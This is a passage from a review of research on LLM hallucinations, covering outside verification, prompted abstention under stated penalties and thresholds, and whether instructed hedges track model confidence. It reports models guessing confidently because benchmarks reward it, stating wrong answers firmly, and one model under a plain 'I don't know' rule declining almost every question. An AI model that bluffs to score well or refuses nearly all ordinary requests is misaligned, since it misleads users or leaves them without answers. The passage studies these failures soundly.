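The source of the evidence matters more than the number of checks. Huang describes Chain-of-Verification, in which a model writes questions about its own draft and answers them separately, so that the draft's wording influences the answers less. This method, like the self-checks in OpenAI's sample prompts, still relies on the memory that produced the draft. Studies of reasoning tasks have found that a model retrying without outside feedback can keep its errors or add new ones. Sampling many answers has a similar weakness,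 since a model may repeat a widespread misconception every time.

Giving the model search results before it writes also supplies new evidence, but OpenAI points out that when the search finds nothing useful, a test that marks answers right or wrong still rewards a guess. A check on the finished text can catch that guess.

Correcting a draft can distort its meaning. Huang reports a comparison of two editing systems that received the same retrieved evidence for the same 150 drafts. EFEC raised the score for how well the evidence supported the text by 12.9 points, but preserved the draft's intended meaning in only 16% of cases. RARR, which is designed to change only unsupported claims, raised the score by 8 points and preserved the meaning in 90% of cases. A developer who looked only at the support score would choose EFEC, and users would often get an answer to a different question.

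A simpler approach is to delete doubtful claims. In a method called conformal factuality, software scores the uncertainty of each claim and removes those whose score exceeds a cutoff. Developers set the cutoff using examples whose claims people have checked, which lets them guarantee a given level of reliability, on average, for similar questions. If the examples are about car accidents, the guarantee doesn't extend to questions about shipping disputes. The remaining text may also be too vague to use.

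A second model can also serve as a check by predicting whether the first one is right. Damani and colleagues trained such a model on the answers of their ordinary Qwen model. Its calibration error was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the unfamiliar tests, close to RLCR's 0.03 and 0.21. On mathematics, it was better than RLCR at separating right answers from wrong ones. This approach leaves the answering model unchanged, though running two models takes more compute. References suit outside checks especially well, because software can look up whether a cited work exists.

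### What training leaves to the prompt

Supporters of prompting reply first that most deployers can't retrain the models they use. A firm that runs an open model can, and Liu and colleagues needed only 2,000 examples for their reinforcement learning, after first training the models on the output format. But the firm would still need engineers and computing power, and it might have to give up a stronger commercial model.

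The reply doesn't apply to outside checks, however. Huang lists RARR and conformal factuality among the methods that need only the text a model produces, so a firm can add them to a rented model. These methods require extra searches and extra calls to a model, and they slow down the answer. A citation rule can make the checking easier, because the software can start from the passage cited for a claim instead of searching for one.

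Supporters also point out that training can't settle how much risk each deployer should accept. He et al. similarly criticise training with a fixed penalty because it builds a single attitude to risk into the model. Their solution puts the target in the prompt, so it amounts to an abstention rule that the model has learned to follow. RLCR leaves the choice to whoever reads the confidence score or writes a program to filter by it.

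Kalai and colleagues, who make the incentive argument, also want prompts to include instructions about risk. In OpenAI's 2025 version of the argument, they propose that benchmark designers state a confidence threshold and the penalty for mistakes in each question's instructions, either in the prompt or in the system message. Such tests would no longer penalize models for caution, but would still let them guess when the instructions call for it. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold.

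If the main benchmarks adopted the idea, developers would have a reason to train models to obey stated penalties, which would probably make deployers' abstention rules work better. Until then, deployers have to use models that may lack this training. Kalai and colleagues' trial gives some reason for hope, since the four commercial models they tested mostly abstained more often when the stated threshold was higher.

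## Whether models hold back more when told that errors are costly

Other researchers have warned models of heavy penalties for wrong answers and seen almost no change in how often the models answer. Judging such a result requires knowing how often a model should abstain at each penalty.

### The threshold a penalty implies

The general formula for announced payoffs becomes simpler when a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering then pays only when

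p > L / (1 + L)

With L = 3, the threshold is 3/4, or 75%. With L = 10, it is 10/11, or about 91%.

A model that is 80% sure of a two-year filing deadline should answer when an error loses 3 points, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. It should abstain when an error loses 10 points, because its expected score falls to 0.8 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2. The model's knowledge of the deadline is the same in both cases, so researchers can ask the same questions with each penalty in the prompt and count how many the model stops answering at the higher one.

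Kalai and colleagues express the penalty for errors differently. Their prompt states a threshold t and gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for an abstention. The expected score for answering is then p, the probability that the answer is right, so answering scores better on average than abstaining when p is above t. This wording rewards abstention and gives the threshold directly, so the model doesn't have to work it out.

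### Raising the penalty

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a direct test called RiskEval. They told models in the system prompt that a right answer would score +1, a wrong one would incur a penalty and "ABSTAIN" would score 0, and they varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 points. The ten models, all from 2025, included GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.2. Most were the smaller, cheaper models in their families. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

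To maximize its expected score, a model should answer only when its confidence is at least 9% at the lowest penalty and 99% at the highest. But the models kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose. Their stated confidence also stayed flat, as it should, since a penalty doesn't change how likely an answer is to be right.

The researchers then explicitly instructed the model to abstain when that confidence was too low. The abstention rate hardly changed. The prompt may have undermined this instruction, because it also included the words "provide your best answer" and didn't state the confidence threshold that the penalty implied.

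Overconfidence explains part of the result. On Humanity's Last Exam, the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next had an average stated confidence of about 94%, so many of its answers would clear a 91% threshold anyway. At penalties of 10 points or more, about half of its decisions agreed with its stated confidence. GPT-5-nano, by contrast, had an average stated confidence of only 51% but answered anyway, and only 19% of its decisions agreed with its stated confidence.

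Zong and colleagues also found that GPT-5 mini did not withhold more of its errors when the penalty for them rose. Their scoring scheme gives 0.4 points for abstaining, so raising the penalty from 1 point to 100 raises the confidence needed to justify answering from 70% to more than 99%. The model abstained on 48% of the questions it would otherwise have answered wrongly at the lower penalty, and on 47% at the higher one.

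### Stating the threshold outright

With their wording, Kalai and colleagues did see four frontier models abstain more as the threshold rose. But Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, points out that at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored less than they would have by abstaining from every question. One can see what this means from the scoring:

score − score for always abstaining = coverage × (accuracy of the given answers − t)

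The left side is negative only if accuracy is below t. So when the prompt asked the models to answer only if they were more than 75% likely to be right, fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right. The models had become more cautious, but not enough to reach 75% accuracy.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, also put a confidence threshold in the prompt. They gave 1,000 SimpleQA questions four answer options each, plus a fifth option to abstain, which they told the models to choose when their confidence was below T%. They raised T from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. As T rose, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, abstained more and its remaining answers became more accurate.

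But GPT-4o did not apply the threshold as written. Moon notes that it abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. With four options, even a blind guess has a 25% chance of being right, so it had no reason to abstain at that threshold. When it was 80% confident in an answer, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only about 46%. GPT-4o therefore abstained too often, the reverse of the error in RiskEval.

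With the original instruction, Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on about a third above that. The researchers then had another model write 20 paraphrases of the instruction. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%, and the researchers used the one that made it abstain on every question. Because they picked the wording for its result, the experiment shows that Gemma can respond to a threshold, but a developer who writes one sentence and doesn't test it may well see as little abstention as the original instruction produced.

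### Whether models have a signal to act on

Kumaran and colleagues have good evidence against the explanation that abstention rates stay flat because models cannot distinguish doubtful answers at all.

The researchers first made GPT-4o answer every question. They measured its confidence from the probability it assigned to the option it chose, adjusted using a separate set of questions. Then they asked the questions again with an option to abstain. Confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second far better than the difficulty of the question, its wording or how easily a search would find relevant material. An increase of 10 percentage points in confidence cut the chance of abstaining by about 12 points.

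To test whether confidence affects abstention, the researchers measured the difference between Gemma 3 27B's internal activity on questions where it was confident and on questions where it wasn't. They then added or subtracted this difference while the model worked on 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of them at the strongest setting towards low confidence, and on 7% at the strongest setting towards high confidence. About two thirds of the effect came from a shift of probability between the real options and the option to abstain, and about a quarter came from a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision.

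A model can use its confidence to decide when to abstain and still withhold many correct answers. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on 56.6%. Assuming the answers it still gave were the same as before, it withheld about 63% of its errors and 53% of its correct answers, which gives a targeting score of about 0.10. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%.

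The choice of models also favours a positive finding. Kumaran and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model states its confidence but doesn't use it to decide whether to answer, software can make that decision. The developer asks for an answer and a confidence score, and discards any answer whose score is below L / (1 + L). Wang and colleagues calculated how this would have affected the results of each of their ten models.

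The figures below are for Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 points or more. The researchers divided the points for each question by 1 + L, where L is the penalty for a wrong answer, so that large penalties wouldn't dominate the average. At a penalty of 10, a right answer counts as 0.09 and a wrong one as −0.91.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Score from its own decisions | Score with the threshold applied outside |
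|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning version | 76% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | −0.78 | −0.46 |

All ten models improved, most by a lot, but none scored above 0, which is what a program would score by abstaining from every question. GPT-5-nano came closest because its stated confidence was so low that the threshold discarded nearly all its answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved least because it was often confident and wrong, and a threshold can't filter out an error stated with 95% confidence. On GPQA Diamond, where the models were more accurate, the best of them scored slightly above 0 at the same penalties. There was little to gain on the school mathematics problems, since most answers were right.

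Much of the improvement therefore comes from answering less, and the table doesn't show how well the software chose which questions to answer. Moon's version of the method is more informative about that choice. Moon asked small open models, in a fresh conversation, whether their own answer was correct, and read the probability they assigned to "yes". That probability needs correcting before use. If answers that a model rates at 95% are right only 60% of the time, the software should treat 95% as 60%. To make this correction, the developer needs questions with known answers.

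When the threshold was 50% and the correction had been fitted to questions of the same kind, the software let through answers to 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were right. When the models decided for themselves, under a prompt that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", they answered 7% of the questions and got 82% of those right. The software scored clearly higher because it kept many more useful answers. At a threshold of 75%, Moon found no clear difference between the two.

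The correction did not always carry over to new material. Moon fitted it on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA, a set of factual questions about subjects that range from famous to obscure. At a threshold of 75%, the software then let through answers to 29% of the PopQA questions and scored lower than it would have by always abstaining. A law firm that fitted its correction on questions about common deadlines might likewise find that it works poorly on unusual ones. The firm would also need enough questions with known answers to fit the correction. With OLMo 3 7B, an open model, 100 such questions were too few for the software to beat always abstaining at the same threshold, but 200 were enough.

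### Paying a model to abstain

I-CALM, a method from Zong and colleagues, puts five principles in the system prompt: tell the truth, treat every topic with respect and humility, make no assumptions without evidence, take responsibility for one's words and their consequences, and honour reason and clarity. None of them mentions abstaining. The user's message contains the payoffs of +1, −1 and +0.4 and a request for a confidence score.

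They compared this prompt with a bare question, with a plain abstention rule ("If you truly don't know, first say 'I don't know'"), and with an outside filter that kept the answers in which the model had stated most confidence. They set the filter to keep as many answers as I-CALM did, so that the comparison would show which method chose better. These are the results on PopQA:

| Model | Method | Coverage | False-answer rate | Targeting score |
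|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Bare question | 97% | 53% | 0.04 |
| GPT-5 mini | "I don't know" rule | 29% | 22% | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 mini | Outside filter | 56% | 32% | 0.48 |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Bare question | 99.9% | 44% | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | "I don't know" rule | 70% | 33% | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Outside filter | 71% | 33% | 0.33 |
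| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 71% | 32% | 0.38 |
| Llama 3 8B | Bare question | 96% | 68% | 0.05 |
| Llama 3 8B | "I don't know" rule | 0.2% | 12% | 0.01 |
| Llama 3 8B | Outside filter | 45% | 57% | 0.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | I-CALM | 45% | 52% | 0.49 |

The plain rule's effect varied widely between models. Gemini still answered most questions, GPT-5 mini answered fewer than a third, and Llama 3 8B answered about 30 out of more than 14,000. Llama's false-answer rate of 12% is the lowest in the table, but under the rule it also withheld more than 99% of the answers it would have got right. A developer who tested such a rule on GPT-5 mini and then moved to a small open model to save money could end up with an assistant that declines almost every question.

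The design of the test may have contributed to the collapse. The prompt told the models in advance to add their best guess after any "I don't know". They could therefore abstain and still give an answer, and Llama may have treated the phrase as a preface to every guess. However, the two larger models got the same instruction and didn't collapse.

I-CALM had a higher targeting score than the plain rule for all three models. The gain was largest for Llama, whose score rose from 0.01 to 0.49. But for GPT-5 mini, the outside filter, which needs no payoffs or principles, did slightly better than I-CALM.

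To see which parts of the prompt mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time for GPT-5 mini:

| Prompt | Coverage | False-answer rate | Targeting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 0.44 |
| Without payoffs | 76% | 43% | 0.33 |
| Without the confidence score | 25% | 26% | 0.30 |
| Without the principles | 68% | 42% | 0.38 |

When the prompt didn't ask for a confidence score, GPT-5 mini answered far fewer questions and withheld many correct answers. Having to give a score seems to have kept it from abstaining too often. The principles also helped, which is surprising for such general advice. In Gemini and Llama, adding them improved the targeting score more than adding a reward for abstention did. When Zong and colleagues extended the test to five models and three sets of questions, the full prompt had the highest targeting score in 14 of the 15 combinations.

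GPT-5 mini responded to the payoffs but did not calculate with them. When the reward for abstaining rose from 0.4 points to 40, the share of would-be errors that the model withheld rose from 48% to 78%. No answer could earn more than 1 point under that scheme, so abstaining every time would have earned the highest score, but GPT-5 mini still gave 68% of the answers it would have got right. When the reward for a right answer was instead raised to 100 points, the confidence needed to justify answering fell to about 1%, but the model still withheld 40% of its errors. This failure to follow the arithmetic was an advantage for users in both cases, but it also means that a developer can't set a confidence threshold of 90% and expect the model to apply it.

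Prompting also did little where the models were least accurate. On SimpleQA-Verified, the test of obscure facts, 87% of GPT-5 mini's answers were wrong when the prompt contained only the question. With I-CALM, it answered 74% of the questions, more than on the easier PopQA, and 87% of its answers were still wrong. Its targeting score was 0.11, and Gemini's was 0.09. Llama scored higher, at 0.27, but 91% of its answers were wrong.

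### How much depends on a single line

A model that abstains more often can seem to be following a threshold when it is reacting to something else in the prompt. Moon separated the two effects by varying the threshold and the format instructions independently. The main tests used 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (small by current standards), from three stages of training. The questions came from TriviaQA and PopQA.

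The prompt used the wording of Kalai and colleagues, with or without the extra line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but it lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the extra line and by 5.5 points without it.

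Even with no scoring rule, the line raised abstention from 4% to 54%. Other wording changes also had large effects. At a threshold of 75%, one paraphrase of the rule produced 35% abstention and another produced 10%. A line that permitted abstention without mentioning a threshold produced 55%.

The flat result could be an artefact, because an abstention rate above 90% has little room to rise. But Moon also tested eight other open models of up to 32 billion parameters. With the extra line, four of them abstained between 38% and 66% of the time, and their abstention rates still rose by no more than 3.4 points as the threshold went from 50% to 90%.

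Some individual decisions were also inconsistent. A model that abstains at a threshold of 50% should also abstain at 90% if its confidence in the answer stays the same. Without the extra line, the models broke this pattern on 13.5% of the questions on average, and the worst model did so on 40%.

To test whether the models understood the threshold but couldn't estimate their own chance of being right, Moon supplied the estimate. Moon showed each model its own earlier answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it. If that probability was 70%, the model should give the answer at a threshold of 50% and withhold it at 90%. The 12 small models averaged 0.04 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly). They averaged 0.18 when the prompt posed the same choice without a question or an answer.

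Two of the larger models, Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B, scored 0.31 and 0.46 in this test with their own answers present. But in the ordinary task, where they had to judge their answers for themselves, they abstained only about 3 points more when the threshold was raised. So being able to compare two numbers in a prompt isn't enough to make a model abstain much more at a higher threshold.

Moon then trained OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain according to the threshold. At a threshold of 75%, the trained model answered only 1% of questions, but it answered more than 90% after Moon added the line "Keep your reply to a few words." A developer could easily put such a line in a system prompt for reasons unrelated to caution.

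### Questions that have no answer

All these experiments used questions with a known answer. AbstentionBench (Kirichenko et al., 2025) tests whether models abstain when a question can't be answered. Zong and colleagues cite it as evidence that a system prompt can materially change abstention without retraining.

That result fits the large effects of wording in the other studies, but it is only indirect evidence about whether models respond to the consequences of errors. When someone asks "How long do I have to sue?" without naming a state, a careful reader can see that a necessary fact is missing. If the user names the state, the question looks complete, and the model has to judge whether its memory of that state's law is reliable. A rule could make a model much better at spotting incomplete questions without improving this judgement.

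In their first abstention prompt, Kumaran and colleagues warned the models that some questions might have no correct option, though every question had one. Some of GPT-4o's abstentions may therefore reflect suspicion that no option was correct rather than doubt about its own knowledge.

### Why the experiments disagree

Model size accounts for some of the disagreement. Kalai and colleagues' frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, while Moon's small models did not, even though Moon used the same wording and tested some of the small models on the same kind of obscure questions. But size can't explain all of it, because Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 are far more capable than GPT-4o, yet they did not respond to penalties in RiskEval, while GPT-4o responded to thresholds.

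The wording probably explains much of that contrast. RiskEval's prompt gave only the points, so a model had to work out that a penalty of 10 means a confidence threshold of 91%. Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o the threshold and told it which number to output above and below it. They also described abstention as asking an all-knowing model for advice, which sounds more like a sensible next step than a failure. Moon reports that Wu and colleagues (2025) stated rewards and penalties for multiple-choice questions and found that frontier models did refuse more as the penalty grew. Those models made better decisions when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score.

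The questions also differ in difficulty and format. On school mathematics, where a model gets nearly everything right, it would rarely abstain under most penalties even if it followed the instructions perfectly. On very obscure facts, it should abstain from almost every question, but it may also be least able to tell which of its answers are wrong. A multiple-choice format makes abstaining easier because it is one of the listed options.

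The reward for abstention is the hardest difference to interpret. GPT-5 mini responded strongly when Zong and colleagues raised that reward and hardly at all when they raised the penalty. This is roughly what one would expect if, as OpenAI argued in 2025, training had taught models that "I don't know" earns nothing. In the wording of Kalai and colleagues, though, the threshold is itself the reward for abstaining, and Moon's models did not respond to it. Moon suggests that whether abstention earns anything matters more than how much it earns. That would fit most of the results, but GPT-5 mini abstained more when the reward rose from 0.4 points to 40. A change from 0.5 to 0.9 may be too small to affect a model's behavior.

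### An experiment on current models

None of these studies tested GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. A researcher could settle most of the disagreement by giving all three the same questions under scoring rules that imply the same threshold in different ways. By the general formula, the threshold is the penalty plus the reward for abstaining, divided by 1 plus the penalty:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Reward for abstaining | Threshold |
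|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 75% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% |
| 10 | 0 | 91% |
| 1 | 0.82 | 91% |

A model that follows the threshold should answer equally often under the first two rules, and less often under the last two. A model that reacts only to the presence of a reward will abstain more under the second and fourth rules than under the first and third.

The researcher should run each rule with and without a sentence that states the threshold as a percentage, and with and without a line that gives the reply to use when abstaining, for a total of 16 prompts. The rule should go in the system prompt, where a developer would put it, whereas Zong and colleagues put their payoffs in the user's message. The forced guesses needed for the targeting score should come from a separate conversation, so that the prospect of guessing later can't affect whether the model abstains. The questions should be ones that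 each model gets right about 60% of the time, including some from real use, such as filing deadlines in particular states. The researcher should also collect each model's stated confidence and apply the same thresholds to it in software.

If coverage was lower under the 91% rules than under the 75% rules with every wording, and the targeting score stayed well above 0, developers could reasonably rely on the model to account for how serious an error is. If coverage fell only when the prompt stated the percentage, developers should state the percentage. If the software still chose better than the model, they should ask the model for its confidence and let the software decide.

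## Whether instructed hedges fall on the claims that are wrong

A hedging rule doesn't remove wrong answers, so its value to the reader depends largely on whether the model hedges the answers most likely to be wrong.

### Hedges that nobody asked for

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) measured how five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, hedge without a hedging rule. The models had a one-line system prompt asking for accurate and concise answers. The researchers asked 142 factual questions in two versions, one complete and one with a key reference removed. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

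The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so a reader who checked only the hedged answers would have found about a quarter of the errors. Hedges were still somewhat informative, since 64% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40% of unhedged ones. Removing the reference raised the error rate from 39% to 52%, but the share of wrong answers that the models hedged rose only from 22% to 27%, a difference that could be chance.

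These figures may understate how much the models hedged. The scoring rules put "likely" in the same class as a plain statement, and the instruction to be concise may have discouraged caveats.

Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, compared five commercial models' use of strengthening and weakening words with the correctness of their answers. The results ranged from perfect agreement to a negative correlation, where surer wording went with wrong answers. The subject and the preceding conversation also strongly influenced how much the models hedged.

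### How researchers score a hedge

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed the measure that most later studies use. It compares two numbers for each claim in an answer.

Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would assign to a claim based only on its wording. A second language model estimates it. In a survey that researchers use as a reference, human readers assigned a probability of about 0.92 to "almost certain", 0.69 to "probably" and 0.51 to "about even".

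The second number is the model's own confidence, which researchers estimate from its consistency. They ask the same question again, usually 20 times, and have the judge check each new answer against the original claim. If 12 of the 20 agree with it, the confidence is 0.6. The score for an answer with N claims is then

faithfulness = 1 − (1/N) × Σ |decisivenessₙ − confidenceₙ|

If a model states flatly "You have three years" and 12 of 20 repeat answers agree, the score is 1 − |1 − 0.6| = 0.6. If it says "You probably have three years", the score rises to 1 − |0.69 − 0.6| = 0.91. Hedging a claim that the model repeats every time also lowers the score.

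A model that never hedged could get a high average score if its answers were mostly consistent. To prevent this, researchers usually sort the answers into ten bins by confidence and give each bin equal weight. The average confidence across the bins is 0.5, so a model that never hedges scores 0.5, the baseline.

Both numbers are rough because people disagree about what hedges mean. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which "possible" covered probabilities from 17% to 89%.

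### What a plain instruction achieves

Without an instruction to hedge, the five GPT and Gemini models that Yona and colleagues tested in 2024 expressed no uncertainty and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Telling the models to hedge when uncertain raised Gemini Ultra's score on PopQA, which has many obscure subjects, from 0.54 to 0.70, and GPT-4 Turbo's from 0.53 to 0.58. On questions that people had typed into a search engine, Gemini Ultra reached only 0.59 and GPT-4 Turbo did not improve. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4 Turbo's PopQA score to 0.63 but lowered Gemini Ultra's to 0.53.

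In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on a much larger scale, with 16 models from 2024 and early 2025, ten sets of questions and four wordings of the hedging rule. The models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without a rule, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of the four wordings for each set of questions. The second range is generous, because a developer has to choose one wording before seeing the results, and no wording was best throughout.

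The researchers also tried 12 more elaborate prompts on five of the models. The best prompt for each model raised scores from 0.56–0.60 to 0.64–0.66. Asking the model to review and reword its answer, much as OpenAI's self-check for GPT-5.2 does, helped GPT-4o-mini (0.57 to 0.64) but hurt Qwen2.5-7B (0.58 to 0.53). A prompt that gave the model a shy personality lowered the scores of both commercial models in the test, so sounding timid in general evidently doesn't make a model tentative in the right places.

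### Telling a model that it can judge its own confidence

MetaFaith is also the name of Liu and colleagues' prompting method, which borrows from the psychology of metacognition, people's awareness of their own thinking. The system prompt describes the model as good at detecting its own uncertainty and lists hedging phrases with the probability that readers attach to each. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 20 versions of the prompt, which all worked about equally well.

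To find out which part mattered, the researchers also tested the phrase list without the description of the model's self-awareness. These are the scores on PopQA:

| Model | Plain hedging rule | Rule and phrase list | Rule, phrase list and description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
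| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

The full prompt beat the plain rule on every model. It raised average scores across all ten sets of questions by as much as 0.24, with little effect on accuracy. At least half of each gain in the table came from the phrase list, which a developer can easily paste into a system prompt. Three graduate students compared the answers on 120 examples and preferred MetaFaith's in 83% of cases. However, they judged how well the wording communicated confidence, so their preference is weak evidence that the hedges fell on claims that were wrong.

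The study of training with metacognitive feedback tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with a similar prompt, and their scores suggest that newer models don't clearly do better.

### Whether the added caution is selective

Critics object that a hedging rule makes a model cautious about everything. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) prefer hedging to abstaining but accept that readers can't use uniform hedging to tell which claims are less reliable. Supporters reply that a better prompt makes the caution selective, and MetaFaith is their best example.

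We can't settle this from the MetaFaith scores, because the measure rewards uniform hedging. If a model put "probably" in front of every answer, its decisiveness would be 0.69 throughout. The average gap between 0.69 and the confidence in the ten bins is about 0.29, so the model would score 0.71 even though its hedges didn't vary with its confidence. A model that put "about even" on every answer would score about 0.75, the maximum for a uniform hedge and as high as any score in the table. The gains could therefore come from better placed hedges, more hedges, or both.

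With a plain rule, most models score well below 0.71, so they can't be saying "probably" all the time, as the simplest form of the objection claims. They mostly still state things flatly. In the 2024 tests, the instruction to hedge lowered average decisiveness only slightly, and the hedges that appeared had little to do with the model's confidence. In the MetaFaith study, 14 of the 16 models showed no reliable correlation between how consistent their answers were on a set of questions and how decisively they worded them.

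A more direct test of selectivity looks at the hedging words. A model that used "perhaps" for claims it is fairly sure of would still be informative if it did so consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for this consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. A system prompt told the models to use at most one uncertainty phrase per sentence when unsure. For each phrase, the researchers averaged the model's confidence over the sentences that contained it, again estimating confidence from repeated answers. They treated the absence of a hedge as one more phrase.

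Average confidence differed little from phrase to phrase. The standard deviation of these averages was about 16% of their mean for GPT-5 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If Gemini's mean were 0.8, a typical phrase would be about 0.06 away from it. A phrase's meaning also changed with the task. When the researchers used a phrase's average to predict GPT-5's confidence in new sentences, they were off by 0.11 on questions of the same kind and 0.26 on other kinds.

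Most models ranked the phrases in a similar order from task to task, but much of that agreement came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Readers can learn something from whether these models hedge, but not much from whether they choose "probably" or "possibly".

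Liu and Cohan then gave four of the models a metacognitive system prompt. The spread between the hedging phrases narrowed in all four, whereas more selective hedging should have widened it. It fell from 22% of the mean to 15% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 29% to 13% for Llama 3.1 8B. This is the best evidence against the supporters' reply, though it covers only four models, none larger than a mid-range commercial model of 2025.

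In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) tested models that reason at length before answering and scored each step of the reasoning. Metacognitive prompts made the answers more accurate but changed faithfulness by roughly zero on average. The researchers also compared an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained on two million long reasoning examples. On graduate-level science questions, the trained version wrote more hesitantly, with decisiveness of 0.46 compared with 0.80, even though its internal confidence was higher, at 0.89 compared with 0.84. In this comparison, the researchers estimated internal confidence from the model's internal activity and word probabilities. The experiments used DeepSeek-R1 and other open models, and they scored reasoning that many products hide from users, so the final answers may follow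 a different pattern.

Gani and colleagues also question the measurement, because their three ways of estimating confidence gave conflicting results. A hedge can therefore look faithful by one estimate and misplaced by another. Over a whole chain of reasoning, the correlation between confidence and decisiveness was 0.63 when they estimated confidence from word probabilities and 0.10 when they used repeated sampling.

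Trained models can also hedge the wrong answers. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained OLMo2 13B to hedge in line with its own uncertainty. The trained model was more faithful overall, but in two of the three versions its largest losses came on questions where it was highly confident, because it hedged answers that it should have stated firmly. Still, training is the only method so far that has scored well above what uniform hedging could achieve, since the small models trained with metacognitive feedback scored above 0.8 on a similar measure.

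Both sides of the dispute claim too much. A plain hedging rule usually adds a few poorly placed hedges rather than making the model hedge everything. A metacognitive prompt brings a model's wording closer to its confidence on average, but nobody has shown that it helps the model hedge the doubtful answers rather than the others.

### Matching the model or matching the truth

Even a perfectly faithful hedge matches only the model's own uncertainty, and a model can be consistently wrong.

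Suppose a model answers 100 questions about filing deadlines. On 70 of them, it gives the same answer 19 times out of 20 and says "almost certainly". On the other 30, only half of its repeat answers agree, and it says the odds are about even. Readers rate the two phrases at 0.92 and 0.51, so the model's faithfulness is close to perfect in both groups, at 0.97 in the first and 0.99 in the second.

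Now suppose that 49 of the 70 firm answers and 15 of the 30 doubtful ones are right. The answers marked "almost certainly" are then right only 70% of the time, and a reader who checks only the doubtful answers will find 15 of the model's 36 errors and miss the other 21.

Conversely, if the model said "about 64% likely" every time, its stated confidence would match its overall accuracy, but its faithfulness in the first group would drop to 0.69.

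Yona, Geva and Matias think that developers should aim for faithfulness anyway, because it is easier to achieve. Faithful hedging requires only that a model have access to its own state, whereas accurate hedging requires detecting when that state matches the facts. They call it an honest mistake when a faithful model firmly states something false, and say that only more knowledge can remove such errors.

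They also argue that the alternative, withholding doubtful answers, loses too many right ones. In their simulation, a model gets 25% of its answers wrong, and its confidence is higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 71% of the time, which they consider typical of published results. To bring its error rate down to 5%, the model would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. If its confidence were higher for the right answer 85% of the time, it would still have to withhold about 28% of them. Hedging keeps the right answers available, but it also leaves the errors in the text for the reader to deal with.

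Models repeat some of their errors consistently. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same trivia questions, and kept 99 after dropping one with a disputed answer. They then asked each question three more times. DeepSeek made nine errors and repeated four of them in all three new answers. Claude made eight and repeated two. Those six answers count as certain by the consistency measure, so a faithful model would have stated them without a hedge.

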